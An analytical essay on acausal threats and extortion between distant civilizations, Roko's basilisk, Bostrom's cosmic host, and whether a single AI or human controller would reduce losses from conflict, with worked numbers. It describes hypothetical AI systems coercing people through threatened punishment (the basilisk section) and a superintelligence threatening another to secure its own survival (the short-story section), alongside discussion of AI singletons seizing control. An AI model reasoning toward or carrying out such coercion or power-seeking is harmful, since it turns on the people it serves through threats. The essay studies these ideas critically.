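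Causal reasoners can get some of the same benefits by planning ahead. If one knew that someone would copy it tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, it would commit today to cooperating, because that commitment would cause all of tomorrow's choices. Oesterheld points out that this works only for copies and predictions made after the commitment. It gives a causal reasoner no reason to cooperate with a civilization that arose independently and cannot be contacted. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that others would also be foolish to cooperate with a causal reasoner, since it would not cooperate in return.

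### How an acausal threat would work

Suppose a distant civilization wants as many monuments to its founder as possible, wherever they stand. It can't build any in the controller's territory, but it reasons that a large universe probably contains controllers that care about suffering. It therefore adopts the following policy. It will predict, as accurately as it can, whether such a controller would fill a galaxy with monuments if the controller knew about the policy. If it predicts that the controller would not, the civilization will create a billion suffering minds.

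The controller works out what other civilizations probably exist and concludes that one of them has this policy. It also believes that the monument-lovers can predict it accurately. They will have predicted whichever choice it makes, so the minds will suffer if it refuses to build the monuments, and nobody will suffer if it builds them. An evidential reasoner that considers a billion suffering minds worse than a wasted galaxy therefore builds the monuments, although nobody has sent it a demand.

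The threat works only if both sides can predict each other well. If the monument-lovers' prediction were unrelated to the controller's decision, the controller couldn't expect less suffering if it gave in. And if the controller couldn't tell whether the monument-lovers would carry out the threat, they could save their resources by doing nothing.

Whether such a threat works also depends on how the threatener reasons. In a case discussed on the Alignment Forum, an agent tries to blackmail someone who lived before it and had read its program. If the later agent reasons causally, it won't use any resources to punish a choice already made, and the earlier agent can see this and ignore the threat. The blackmail can work only if the later agent treats its decision as linked to the earlier agent's prediction of it.

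In another version of the threat, the threatener simulates the controller at the moment of decision and punishes any simulated controller that refuses. If there are 99 simulations and one original, all with the same experiences, the controller should arguably think it 99% likely that it is simulated. If giving in would lower its utility by 5 and the punishment would lower it by 100, refusing has an expected loss of 99. Even a causal reasoner would then give in if it cared about its own fate, because its refusal would cause its own punishment.

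A controller that cares only about how much good the universe contains has no special reason to worry that it might be one of the simulations. It would weigh the suffering of 99 simulated minds against the loss of a real galaxy, and the galaxy would probably matter more. If the threatener is running the simulation to test whether the threat would work, refusing inside it can also protect the original by showing that the threat would fail.

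### The threatener's sum

Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target complies and loses 1 if it carries out the threat, and that without a threat the target would do nothing for it. If the target complies with probability *p*, making the threat is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the target already had a 10% chance of doing what the threatener wanted, the threat would have to raise that chance above 2 in 11, or about 18%, to be worth making.

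A target that predictably ignores threats has a *p* of zero. Anyone who threatened it would expect to lose 1, so nobody has a reason to threaten it. The target loses nothing by this policy as long as threateners notice it and care about their own expected loss.

But a threatener may not be able to tell which targets would refuse and which would comply. The table shows the outcomes when it faces 100 targets it can't tell apart and threatens all of them whenever it expects to gain.

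| Targets that would comply | Threatener's gain from threatening all 100 | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 (it makes none) |
| 5 | −45 | 0 (it makes none) |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 120 | 80 |
| 50 | 450 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

Threats do the most damage when just enough targets give in to make them worthwhile. If only five of the 100 targets would comply, the threatener makes no threats, but if ten would, it threatens all 100 and carries out the threat against the 90 that refuse. A civilization that gives in therefore endangers others that don't, even if it never learns that they exist. A threatener that could tell which targets would comply would threaten only those, and would never have to carry out a threat.

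### Where a policy of refusal runs into trouble

Some threateners may have committed to carrying out their threats before they considered that a target might refuse, as in a commitment race. Suppose there are 1,000 possible threateners. Ten of them will threaten the controller and punish refusal whatever they predict it will do, and the other 990 will make threats only if they expect to gain from it. The controller loses 10 units of value for each demand it meets and 200 for each punishment. It loses 2,000 units if it refuses everyone, because ten threateners punish it, and 10,000 if it gives in to everyone, because all 1,000 then make demands.

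The controller loses much less by refusing here, but this depends on the size of the punishment. If each punishment took 2,000 from it, refusing would lose it 20,000, more than giving in would. With ten stubborn threateners in 1,000, the controller loses the same amount either way when a punishment is 100 times as bad as a demand. Giving in only to the ten would give the other 990 a reason to become just as stubborn.

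An updateless controller would choose the policy that would have looked best before it knew about any particular threatener. It's not obvious how much else it should ignore, and depending on the starting point, stubborn threateners might look very rare or common. Two civilizations that both follow updateless decision theory could start from different assumptions and each expect the other to give way.

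Refusal also works less well against a threatener that enjoys the harm. If carrying out the threat loses it 1 unit of value but gives it satisfaction worth 0.9, its net loss is only 0.1, and the threat is worth making if the chance of compliance is above about 1%. If the satisfaction is worth more than the loss, it would do the harm even if no one could ever give in. Giving in to such a threatener might prevent the harm when refusing would not, but it would also give other civilizations a reason to acquire the same tastes.

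The controller also has to distinguish threats from hard bargains. Suppose a distant civilization runs factories that make its workers suffer, and would close them in return for a galaxy of monuments. If it would have run the factories anyway, the trade brings a real improvement. If it built them only because it expected to get something for closing them, the controller is being extorted, although the factories and the demand are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the controller has to work out what the civilization would have done if it had no hope of influencing anyone, which is hard from another part of the universe. Comparing the outcome with a universe in which the civilization had never existed doesn't help, because the controller would prefer that universe in both cases.

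The controller will miss good trades if it refuses anything that resembles a threat, but if it refuses only undisguised threats, extorters will learn to present their demands as offers.

### Why these threats probably fail against humans

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted on the Less Wrong forum in 2010. Roko worried that a singleton, in the form of a benevolent future AI, might have committed itself to punish people who knew about dangers to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Expecting this punishment would encourage people to donate, which would make the AI more likely to come into existence. According to Alignment Forum, most Less Wrong users rejected the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Less Wrong, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which attracted far more attention to it.

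In 2014, Yudkowsky argued that such threats wouldn't work because, once the AI existed, punishing people would use up resources without changing what they had done. He accepted that this reason is weaker if causal decision theory is wrong, and gave two others. First, each side would have to know a great deal about how the other makes decisions, and he thought nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Second, the AI would do best if people believed in the punishment but it never carried it out. People could rule out this bluff only if they knew the AI's reasoning very well, and they have no good reason to seek that knowledge.

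His advice was to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that people should avoid thinking about such threats if doing so is dangerous, and that worrying about them is mostly a waste of time if it isn't.

People also know too little to tell what is being demanded of them. Someone who can imagine an AI that punishes people for not helping to build it can just as easily imagine a rival AI that punishes those who did help. Without detailed knowledge of either, people have no reason to obey one rather than the other.

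*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* calls the usual reassurances inconclusive. One possible gap in them is that an AI might carry out its threat if this made people even slightly more likely to comply. With the figures used above, the increase would have to be about nine percentage points. But if the AI would gain a million times as much from compliance as it would lose by punishing people, an increase of about one in a million would be enough. The argument that people know too little about such an AI is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how much the AI stands to gain.

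### Why a single controller is exposed

Much of this reassurance depends on the limits of human minds, and a controller with advanced AI might not have those limits. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AI probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens after people have built advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values, because that argument would no longer apply.

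A singleton would have the computing power to model distant minds in far more detail than any human could. If it cares what happens in the rest of the universe, it will want to know who lives there, and it may hope to make acausal trades that benefit both sides. But much the same knowledge that it needs for trade would also make it a target for acausal threats. Having no rivals at home would not protect it, because its police and fleets cannot affect the threatener.

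A single controller that reliably refused threateners' demands could stop any of its subjects from giving in on their own, and could forbid them to model distant threateners in detail. Without such a controller, if 100 independent powers looked alike from a distance and ten of them would give in, a threatener using the earlier calculation would threaten all 100. But, as with aliens at its border, a mistake by the controller would put its whole territory at risk. The controller would also have to make sure that its own factions couldn't give in secretly.

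An AI could discover a threat before it knew how to respond, because its abilities might develop in the wrong order. Working out which simulations probably exist is largely a matter of mathematics and physics, which AI may master early. Deciding how to respond raises questions about rational choice and ethics that people have debated for decades without settling. Once the AI had settled which universes it cared about, finding the policy that did best across them would arguably also be a mathematical problem, but it would still need to decide which outcomes to care about, and how much.

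Uncertainty about values makes a controller easier to exploit. Suppose a threatener will create a billion suffering minds unless the controller gives up resources that could support two billion happy ones. If suffering and happiness count equally, the controller can refuse and create the happy minds, which would more than make up for the harm. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, they wouldn't. A controller that didn't know which view was right wouldn't know whether it should refuse, and a threatener that was good at predicting its behavior could exploit that doubt.

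The controller could postpone the problem by not modelling distant civilizations that might threaten it until it understood the subject better. It would still have to think about them enough to know roughly what to avoid, but deciding never to respond to a certain kind of threat requires much less detail than simulating the minds that might make it.

### What other civilizations would do

If there are vast numbers of civilizations, the controller's exposure to threats depends on what share of them make threats. In the short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly built superintelligence reasons that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe and that an older one will destroy it. It simulates this older superintelligence and threatens to wreck a region of space unless the two agree on terms. The simulated superintelligence replies that it reasoned the same way when it was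 new, since it could not know that it was the oldest.

The two civilizations agree that whichever turns out to be stronger will protect the other's values where this isn't too inconvenient. If each has a 50% chance of being the stronger, the agreement replaces a 50% risk of losing everything with near-certainty of keeping something. Not every civilization would accept this. One reader of the story points out that a superintelligence that valued every extra unit of territory equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

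The agreement in the story also depends on threats. The elder says that if it exists, it will destroy any superintelligence that hasn't promised to spare the biological civilization destined to create the elder. A reader objects that once the elder exists, it gains nothing by carrying out the threat and might lose the war it started. Even a rule that protects the weak may depend on someone being willing to carry out a risky threat with nothing left to gain.

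Oesterheld argues for a kind of cooperation that needs no threats. Suppose we care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left where we are. We can add 1 unit to our own goal or 100 to the goals of distant civilizations, for example by creating a happy society that produces art and science. A distant art-lover may face the reverse choice, in a world full of art where a little effort would prevent a great deal of suffering. If our helping raises the probability that she helps too by more than one percentage point, we do better by helping. The civilization we help doesn't have to be the one that helps us, because our choice is evidence of how similar reasoners behave.

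The same reasoning discourages threats. Oesterheld says that giving up opportunities to exploit others makes it more likely that similar reasoners elsewhere do the same. Suppose a civilization expects to gain 2 from making a threat, but would lose 10 each time another civilization threatened it. If making the threat is evidence that each of 100 similar civilizations is one percentage point more likely to threaten it, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10. This exceeds the gain, so the civilization shouldn't make the threat. The argument restrains only civilizations that reason this way and resemble possible threateners closely enough. Oesterheld doesn't think decisions on Earth are often linked closely enough for such cooperation, and relies on the universe being vast enough to contain enough similar minds.

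A related proposal is that civilizations should look for norms that nearly everyone could accept instead of making separate deals with distant strangers. If two civilizations simulate each other in full, each simulation must contain the other, without end. They can avoid this by using a short proof about what the other will do. Let *x* be the statement that both cooperate, and suppose each will cooperate once it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. A proof of *x* would also prove this conditional, so both would cooperate and *x* would be true. This argument itself proves the conditional, so both cooperate without running any simulations.

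Respect for boundaries is one candidate for such a norm. Civilizations might agree not to enter one another's territory without consent and not to fill it with copies of themselves. Most civilizations that survive probably want to go on existing, so they would have reason to support a rule that protected them.

They might also support a rule against acausal threats, since any civilization that could gain from making one could also suffer from one. The monument-lovers can gain from a threat only because they care about places they can't reach, and someone else could threaten to fill those places with insults to their founder. A civilization that cared only about its own territory would be safe from acausal threats but would have nothing to gain by making them. Some civilizations would be more exposed than others, though, and the most powerful or least vulnerable might still prefer a universe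 without the rule. Short proofs could also make threats more credible, if they let one civilization prove that another would carry out its threat.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) takes the idea of universal norms further. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite or one of many, or we may be living in a simulation, which would have at least one simulator. Members of the host could influence places they can't reach by making their own behaviour depend on how they expect people there to act. Acausal threats work the same way, but Bostrom is mainly interested in norms that we would have reason to respect. He argues that we should build AI that follows these norms and approaches the host with humility.

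Some of his reasons for following cosmic norms are moral. For example, a passenger on a sleeper train may leave the window open because everyone else in the compartment has asked for it, even if he is strong enough to close it. Other reasons are prudential, since following the norms could affect what happens to us or to things we care about. A controller that complies only for prudential reasons may be hard to distinguish from one that gives in to threats, and an extorter could try to pass off its own demands as cosmic norms.

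Bostrom leaves open whether the host is united, indifferent or at war with itself. He suggests that even enemies might favour a norm that ended their conflict, as two warring countries might both want an arbiter strong enough to stop them. An arbiter for civilizations that can never meet would have to work through prediction alone.

Critics point out that the idea depends on many assumptions. The host's members have to reason in ways we would recognise, coordinate with one another, and have stable preferences about places they can't reach. Those preferences have to give us some reason to comply, and our AI has to be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17%. Advanced civilizations might instead be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, hide from one another, or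 lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. And if one member can impose a rule on the others with almost no effort, the result is domination rather than a shared norm.

The controller could be threatened even if civilizations shared no norms. A threat needs only one civilization that can predict the controller, wants something from it and is willing to do harm. But if minds that evolved separately are too different to predict one another, neither threats nor cooperation would work.

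### Whether the whole idea is mistaken

If causal decision theory is right, a rational target never gives in to a threat from a civilization it can't affect, unless it suspects that it is in a simulation. If the civilization threatens to cause suffering unless the target builds monuments, for example, building them would do nothing to prevent the suffering. A rational threatener would also see no point in carrying out the threat, since doing so couldn't cause the target to build them.

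Philosophers are divided over causal decision theory. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. A causal reasoner takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% just one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld himself finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it.

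*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a non-causal theory that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend, restates the standard view that it would be better to be irrational in some situations, such as blackmail. On that view, someone known never to pay will attract fewer blackmailers, but a person already facing one may still do best to pay, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. Defenders of refusal as a policy reply that this reasoning is what attracts blackmailers.

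Causal reasoners and their opponents mostly agree that the target of an acausal threat should refuse. A causal reasoner refuses because giving in can't help, and many opponents refuse because a policy of giving in invites threats. Evidential reasoners who give in after working out that they face a threat are still vulnerable, as are causal reasoners who think they may be simulated. Oesterheld notes that even in Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner might take only the closed box if it thought it could be the predictor's simulation and cared about the money the real person would receive.

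Acausal threats may also fail because the threatener predicts too poorly, whichever decision theory is right, though fairly poor prediction might be enough. Suppose the controller would lose 5 units of value by giving in and 100 if the threatened harm occurred. If the threatener predicts correctly with probability *q*, and punishes whenever it predicts a refusal, giving in lowers the chance of harm by 2*q* − 1. An evidential reasoner who was sure the threatener existed would then give in if *q* were above 52.5%.

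But the controller can't be sure that any particular threatener exists. If it puts the chance at one in a million and *q* at 90%, the harm would have to exceed 6.25 million to justify giving in. Some threateners might promise that much harm. The controller would then have to consider all the other improbable civilizations making equally large threats, including those that demand the opposite. If it had no reason to think one more likely than another, their demands would cancel out.

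The threatener has a similar problem, since it has to pick out a real kind of controller from an enormous number of possible ones. If studying each possible target reduced its payoff by 0.5, the chance of compliance in the earlier calculation would have to be above 13.6% instead of 9%. It would also waste that effort whenever it studied a controller that didn't exist. Better computers would reduce the effort each attempt takes, but neither side could ever check its guesses against the other's behaviour.

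## How large a share of the losses would remain

The loss from conflict in a multipolar world has four parts. Fighting, racing and extortion between independent powers cause a loss of *R*. Coups, disputed successions and disloyal delegates inside each power add *I*. Alien civilizations may add *A*, and civilizations that nobody can contact may add *C* through acausal threats. Each letter is an expected loss, which weights every possible loss by its probability.

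A single controller removes *R*, because it has no rivals at the top. The other three parts remain, though they may grow or shrink. If *I*₁, *A*₁ and *C*₁ are their sizes under one controller, then

remaining share = (*I*₁ + *A*₁ + *C*₁) / (*R* + *I* + *A* + *C*).

Fighting with breakaway settlements counts toward *I*₁, because the controller governed them at the start. The sum excludes losses that come only from the controller's aims.

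Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the remaining share. The two cases below use invented numbers to show how the sum changes with its inputs.

### Two invented cases

Losses are in percentage points of the value that the future would have without conflict.

| | *R* | *I* | *A* | *C* | Total | Left under one controller | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 20% |
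| First case, internal losses triple | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Second case | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Second case, internal losses triple | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 92% |

The first case suits someone who expects fierce rivalry between independent powers and thinks aliens are rare or far away. The second suits someone who expects independent powers to keep most of their agreements, but who also expects dangerous aliens nearby and takes acausal threats seriously. A firm believer in causal decision theory would instead put *C* close to zero. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that some decision theories, like some moral views, are more vulnerable to threats than others.

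Uniting the world doesn't automatically increase the expected loss from internal conflict. If each of ten equal powers has a 10% chance of a civil war that would destroy a tenth of what it owns, the expected loss is 1% of the total. It is also 1% if a single controller owns everything and faces the same chance of a civil war that would destroy the same share. The loss grows if the larger prize makes people rebel more often or fight longer, or if the losers keep fighting because they have no foreign country to flee to. Loyal AI guards could reduce it.

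Internal struggles can also bring rivalry back. In the first case, a one-in-five chance that a disputed succession soon splits the controller into rival powers would add back 2 of the 10 points that unification saved. The remaining loss would then be 4.5 points, the same as if internal losses had tripled.

In the second case, aliens and acausal threats account for eight of the nine remaining points. Independent powers would face these threats too, so the high remaining share limits what centralization can gain but isn't an argument against a single controller. The controller removes three of the four points that arise at home. If losses to outsiders stay the same, it does more harm than good only if internal losses rise by more than the losses from rivalry that it ended. That would mean a rise from 1 to above 4 points in the second case, and from 1 to above 11 in the first.

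Someone who distrusts all these numbers can still make a rough comparison. If the other losses stay the same, less than half of the total remains when rivalry between top powers causes more loss than everything else combined. If internal losses triple, less than half remains only when the losses from rivalry exceed the losses to outsiders plus five times the original internal losses.

The calculation starts once the controller is in place, so it leaves out any losses from establishing it. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, suggests that an AI singleton could free civilization from war or trigger a catastrophic new one. If an attempt to take control had a 20% chance of starting a war that destroyed half of the future's value, the expected loss would be 10 points. That would cancel the whole saving in the first case and be more than three times the saving in the second.

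Simple addition also works only for small losses, because aliens can't destroy what a war has already destroyed. Suppose rivalry and aliens would each destroy 60% of whatever they found. Together they would leave 40% of 40%, or 16%, so the total loss would be 84%, not the 120% that addition gives. Ending rivalry would still leave the 60% loss from aliens, which is 71% of the total loss, although addition suggests that only half would remain.

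### When a small share is still a large loss

A future can be bad even if only a small share of the losses remains. Suppose that a multipolar world puts 10% of its resources into executed threats, and that one unit of harm counts as much as a hundred units of good. By the formula for executed threats, the loss is 10.1 times the value of a future without them. A controller that prevented 90% of the threats would reduce the loss to 1.01 times that value. Only 10% of the loss would remain, but the future would still be slightly worse than an empty one. The controller would have to prevent 99% of the threats to keep about 90% of the value.

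*Convergence and Compromise* describes views that total good and bad things separately and limit how much each total can count. On these views, a controller could prevent most of the harmful activity without improving the future. Suppose that bad things reach their limit when 0.5% of all resources is spent on harm. If a controller cuts executed threats from 5% of resources to 0.5%, bad things are still at their limit. The controller leaves 10% of the harmful spending in place, but practically 100% of the loss in value.

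Averaging the shares from different scenarios can also mislead. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, conflict in a multipolar world would destroy 100 points of value, and 10 of those would still be lost under a controller. In the other, it would destroy 1 point, and 0.9 would still be lost. The two shares are 10% and 90%, which average 50%. But a controller would reduce the expected loss from 50.5 points to 5.45, so about 11% would remain. Someone unsure which scenario is right should therefore average the losses across scenarios before calculating the share.

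### Powerholders who would ruin the future

Most rival powers want something from one another, but a few might want destruction for its own sake. Forethought calls these powers "destroyers" in *The value of moral diversity* (2026), a paper on how many powerholders would be best for the future.

In Forethought's model, an auction divides the resources of space among several types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want as much space as bodhisattvas do, but for something incompatible, such as keeping it untouched. "Easygoers", the great majority, care mostly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies and leave the rest to the other two types. With two bodhisattvas and three rivals, the future achieves two fifths of its possible value. A single "destroyer" reduces this to zero, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay, or by starting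 a wasteful race through space because it values fast expansion for its own sake.

Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million powerholders are destroyers, and it treats each power of ten in that range as equally likely. If the rate is *d*, the chance of at least one destroyer among *N* powerholders is 1 − (1 − *d*)ᴺ.

| Powerholders | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | Average over Forethought's range |
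|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.000001% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% | 56% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 98% |

If one in 100,000 powerholders is a destroyer, the chance of at least one destroyer is 0.001% with one powerholder, about 10% with 10,000, and nearly 100% with a million. Averaged over the possible rates, the chance with a million is only 56%, because destroyers may be so rare that even a million powerholders would probably include none.

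Forethought finds that adding powerholders improves the future until there are about 10,000 of them, and makes it worse beyond that. Without destroyers, the future's value would keep rising until there were between 100,000 and a million powerholders, then level off. The first few thousand help because any one powerholder is very unlikely to be a bodhisattva, so with few powerholders a destroyer would have little to ruin.

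If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 people, and destroyers one in 100,000, the expected value is 0.01% of the maximum with one powerholder, 39% with 10,000, 18% with 100,000 and about 0.002% with a million. The best number of powerholders is roughly 15,000. It would be about 5,500 if destroyers were ten times as common, and about 50,000 if they were a thousand times as rare. The best number therefore changes only ninefold when the guessed destroyer rate changes ten-thousandfold.

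But most of this result comes from the ruler's aims rather than from conflict. A lone ruler does badly in the model because he probably doesn't want the best use of distant galaxies, and the total for conflict losses doesn't include the value lost that way. If only destruction counted, one randomly chosen powerholder would always be safer than several.

Forethought doubts that one powerholder could ruin the universe alone, because it expects the others to foresee the most plausible plan, which is to spread into space and work in secret. The size of the risk depends on why a lone powerholder would fail. If there is a 5% chance that physics allows anyone to ruin the universe, the risk can't exceed 5%, however many powerholders there are. If physics does allow it but the others stop 99 attempts out of 100, a rate of one destroyer per 100,000 powerholders effectively falls to one in 10 million.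 The chance of ruin is then about 0.1% with 10,000 powerholders and about 10% with a million.

The same question matters to people who want control of AI spread widely. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk and wants many people to have access to many competing AI systems. He says he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

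### What the destroyer model leaves out

A lone ruler who is a destroyer meets no resistance, but when many people hold power, the others might stop a destroyer among them. If powerholders were chosen at random, 10,000 of them would be as safe as a lone ruler only if they stopped all but one in 10,000 attempts at destruction. But a world ruler wouldn't be chosen at random, and Forethought warns that many of the ways in which power becomes concentrated tend to favour bad people. If one person in 100,000 were a destroyer, and the struggle for control made destroyers a thousand times as common among winners, a lone ruler would have a 1% chance of being one. Then 10,000 ordinary powerholders would need to stop only nine in ten attempts to be as safe as the lone ruler.

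*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) describes how the future would similarly depend on one party if the controller were an AI, which would decide what happened to the whole universe unless grabby aliens exist. If the AI shared humanity's collective interests or those of a reasonably selfless person, the future would probably be valuable. If it didn't, at best it would replace everything with something worthless, and at worst there could be suffering on an astronomical scale. Neither of these bad outcomes requires fighting, so a controller could eliminate all losses from conflict and still ruin the future.

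The model also treats every powerholder as an independent draw from the population. But ten colleagues who seize power together may have similar backgrounds and beliefs, so they would provide much less variety than ten random people and fewer independent chances of including a destroyer. Forethought considers this problem most serious for small groups.

Finally, the model doesn't count what a powerholder could extort by threatening to destroy the universe. A reckless extorter who doesn't want destruction might collect concessions for a very long time without carrying out the threat. Successful extortion belongs in *R* in the sum of losses, but under the model the future would be rated perfectly good as long as the extorter didn't count as a destroyer.

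### How the parts affect one another

The two invented cases hold losses to outsiders fixed, but putting one controller in charge could change those losses. A mistaken policy, such as one toward aliens at the border, could lose the controller everything, while independent powers would rarely all make the same mistake. If each decision-maker independently has a 10% chance of such a mistake, ten equal powers have only about a 0.015% chance of losing more than half of the total. The average loss of territory is 10% under either arrangement.

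The difference matters if value has a ceiling that one or two surviving powers could almost reach. The expected loss of value is then close to zero for the ten powers but still 10% for the controller. The survivors might also be able to resettle what the others lost.

A controller might make fewer mistakes, since it could put more effort into studying outsiders than any of the ten powers could. But it might have nobody willing to point out its errors. Forethought thinks a lone ruler could end up surrounded by people who depend on him and won't challenge his views. It expects equals who disagree to improve one another's thinking, and it expects most of the benefit to come from going from one powerholder to tens or hundreds. Forethought makes this argument about moral reflection, but it plausibly applies to foreign policy too.

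Independent powers can also all make the same mistake. If all ten rely on advice from the same AI model, a flaw in that model could mislead them all. If such a shared flaw accounts for half of the 10% chance of error, they have about a 5% chance of losing everything at once. Naam hopes that people will use their AI systems to check one another's. This would reduce the danger only if the systems didn't share flaws.

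Independent powers may undercut one another's refusal to give in to threats. In the earlier calculation, the threatener needs a chance of compliance above about 9%. Suppose it threatens to create a billion suffering minds, which every power would hate, unless at least one power meets its demand in full. A single controller with a 5% chance of giving in isn't worth threatening. But if two powers each have an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, so the threat becomes worthwhile. With a hundred such powers, the chance is 99.4%.

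Each power would prefer that another give in to the threat, which might make all of them slower to do so. But with a hundred powers, each one's chance of giving in would have to fall below about 0.1% to make the threat unprofitable. The powers could instead sign a treaty against giving in and inspect one another to enforce it. If the treaty worked, they would get the benefit of a single controller's refusal while remaining independent in other matters.

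These effects could noticeably change the remaining share. Suppose one controller's correlated mistakes doubled the loss from aliens, while its firmer refusal to give in halved the loss from acausal threats. In the first case, with internal losses unchanged, the remaining loss would be 1 + 2 + 0.25 = 3.25 points, or 26% of the original total. In the second case, it would be 1 + 10 + 1.5 = 12.5 points, or 104%, so the controller would do slightly more harm than good. If a unified policy instead halved both losses, 5 of the 12 points would remain in the second case, or 42%. Of the losses to outsiders, only these changes count for or against the controller, because independent powers would have faced the original losses anyway.

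### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The best data are on internal struggles, because historians and political scientists have counted how often dictators and monarchs fell, and how. But those records cover rulers of single countries who relied on other people to govern, and they don't measure how much of the long-term future each struggle destroyed. The suggestion that higher stakes might triple internal losses is a guess.

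Wars between states also have a long record, but no state has yet fought using AI far more capable than people, or bargained over whole galaxies. Nobody has measured what share of a future civilization's resources would go into carrying out threats.

Astronomy and the history of life on Earth provide some evidence about how many alien civilizations there are and how far away they might be. Predictions about whether those civilizations would fight, trade or make threats rest on theory. Acausal threats have the least evidence. Estimating the damage they would do requires assumptions about which decision theory distant minds follow, how well they can predict one another and what they want, and nobody can check these assumptions by observing those minds.

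The rates in the destroyer model are guesses too. Forethought estimates the share of bodhisattvas by multiplying three rough figures. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those might reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of the people who meet both conditions might start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought gives only an overall range for destroyers.

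Published models also address whether the world will have one controller or several. *The Polarity Problem* models the chance of a multipolar outcome among superintelligent AI systems. Its main parameters are how long an attacker needs to develop an attack, how long the defender needs to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind. For example, if an attack takes six months to develop and the defence takes four, a defender who starts three months late will finish a month too late. Such a model could help predict whether one power will defeat the others, but a separate estimate is needed of how much conflict would destroy in each world.

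The loss from rivalry may affect the remaining share more than any other input does. If it were 3 points instead of 10 in the first case, with everything else unchanged, 45% of the total would remain under one controller. If it were 30 points, 8% would remain.
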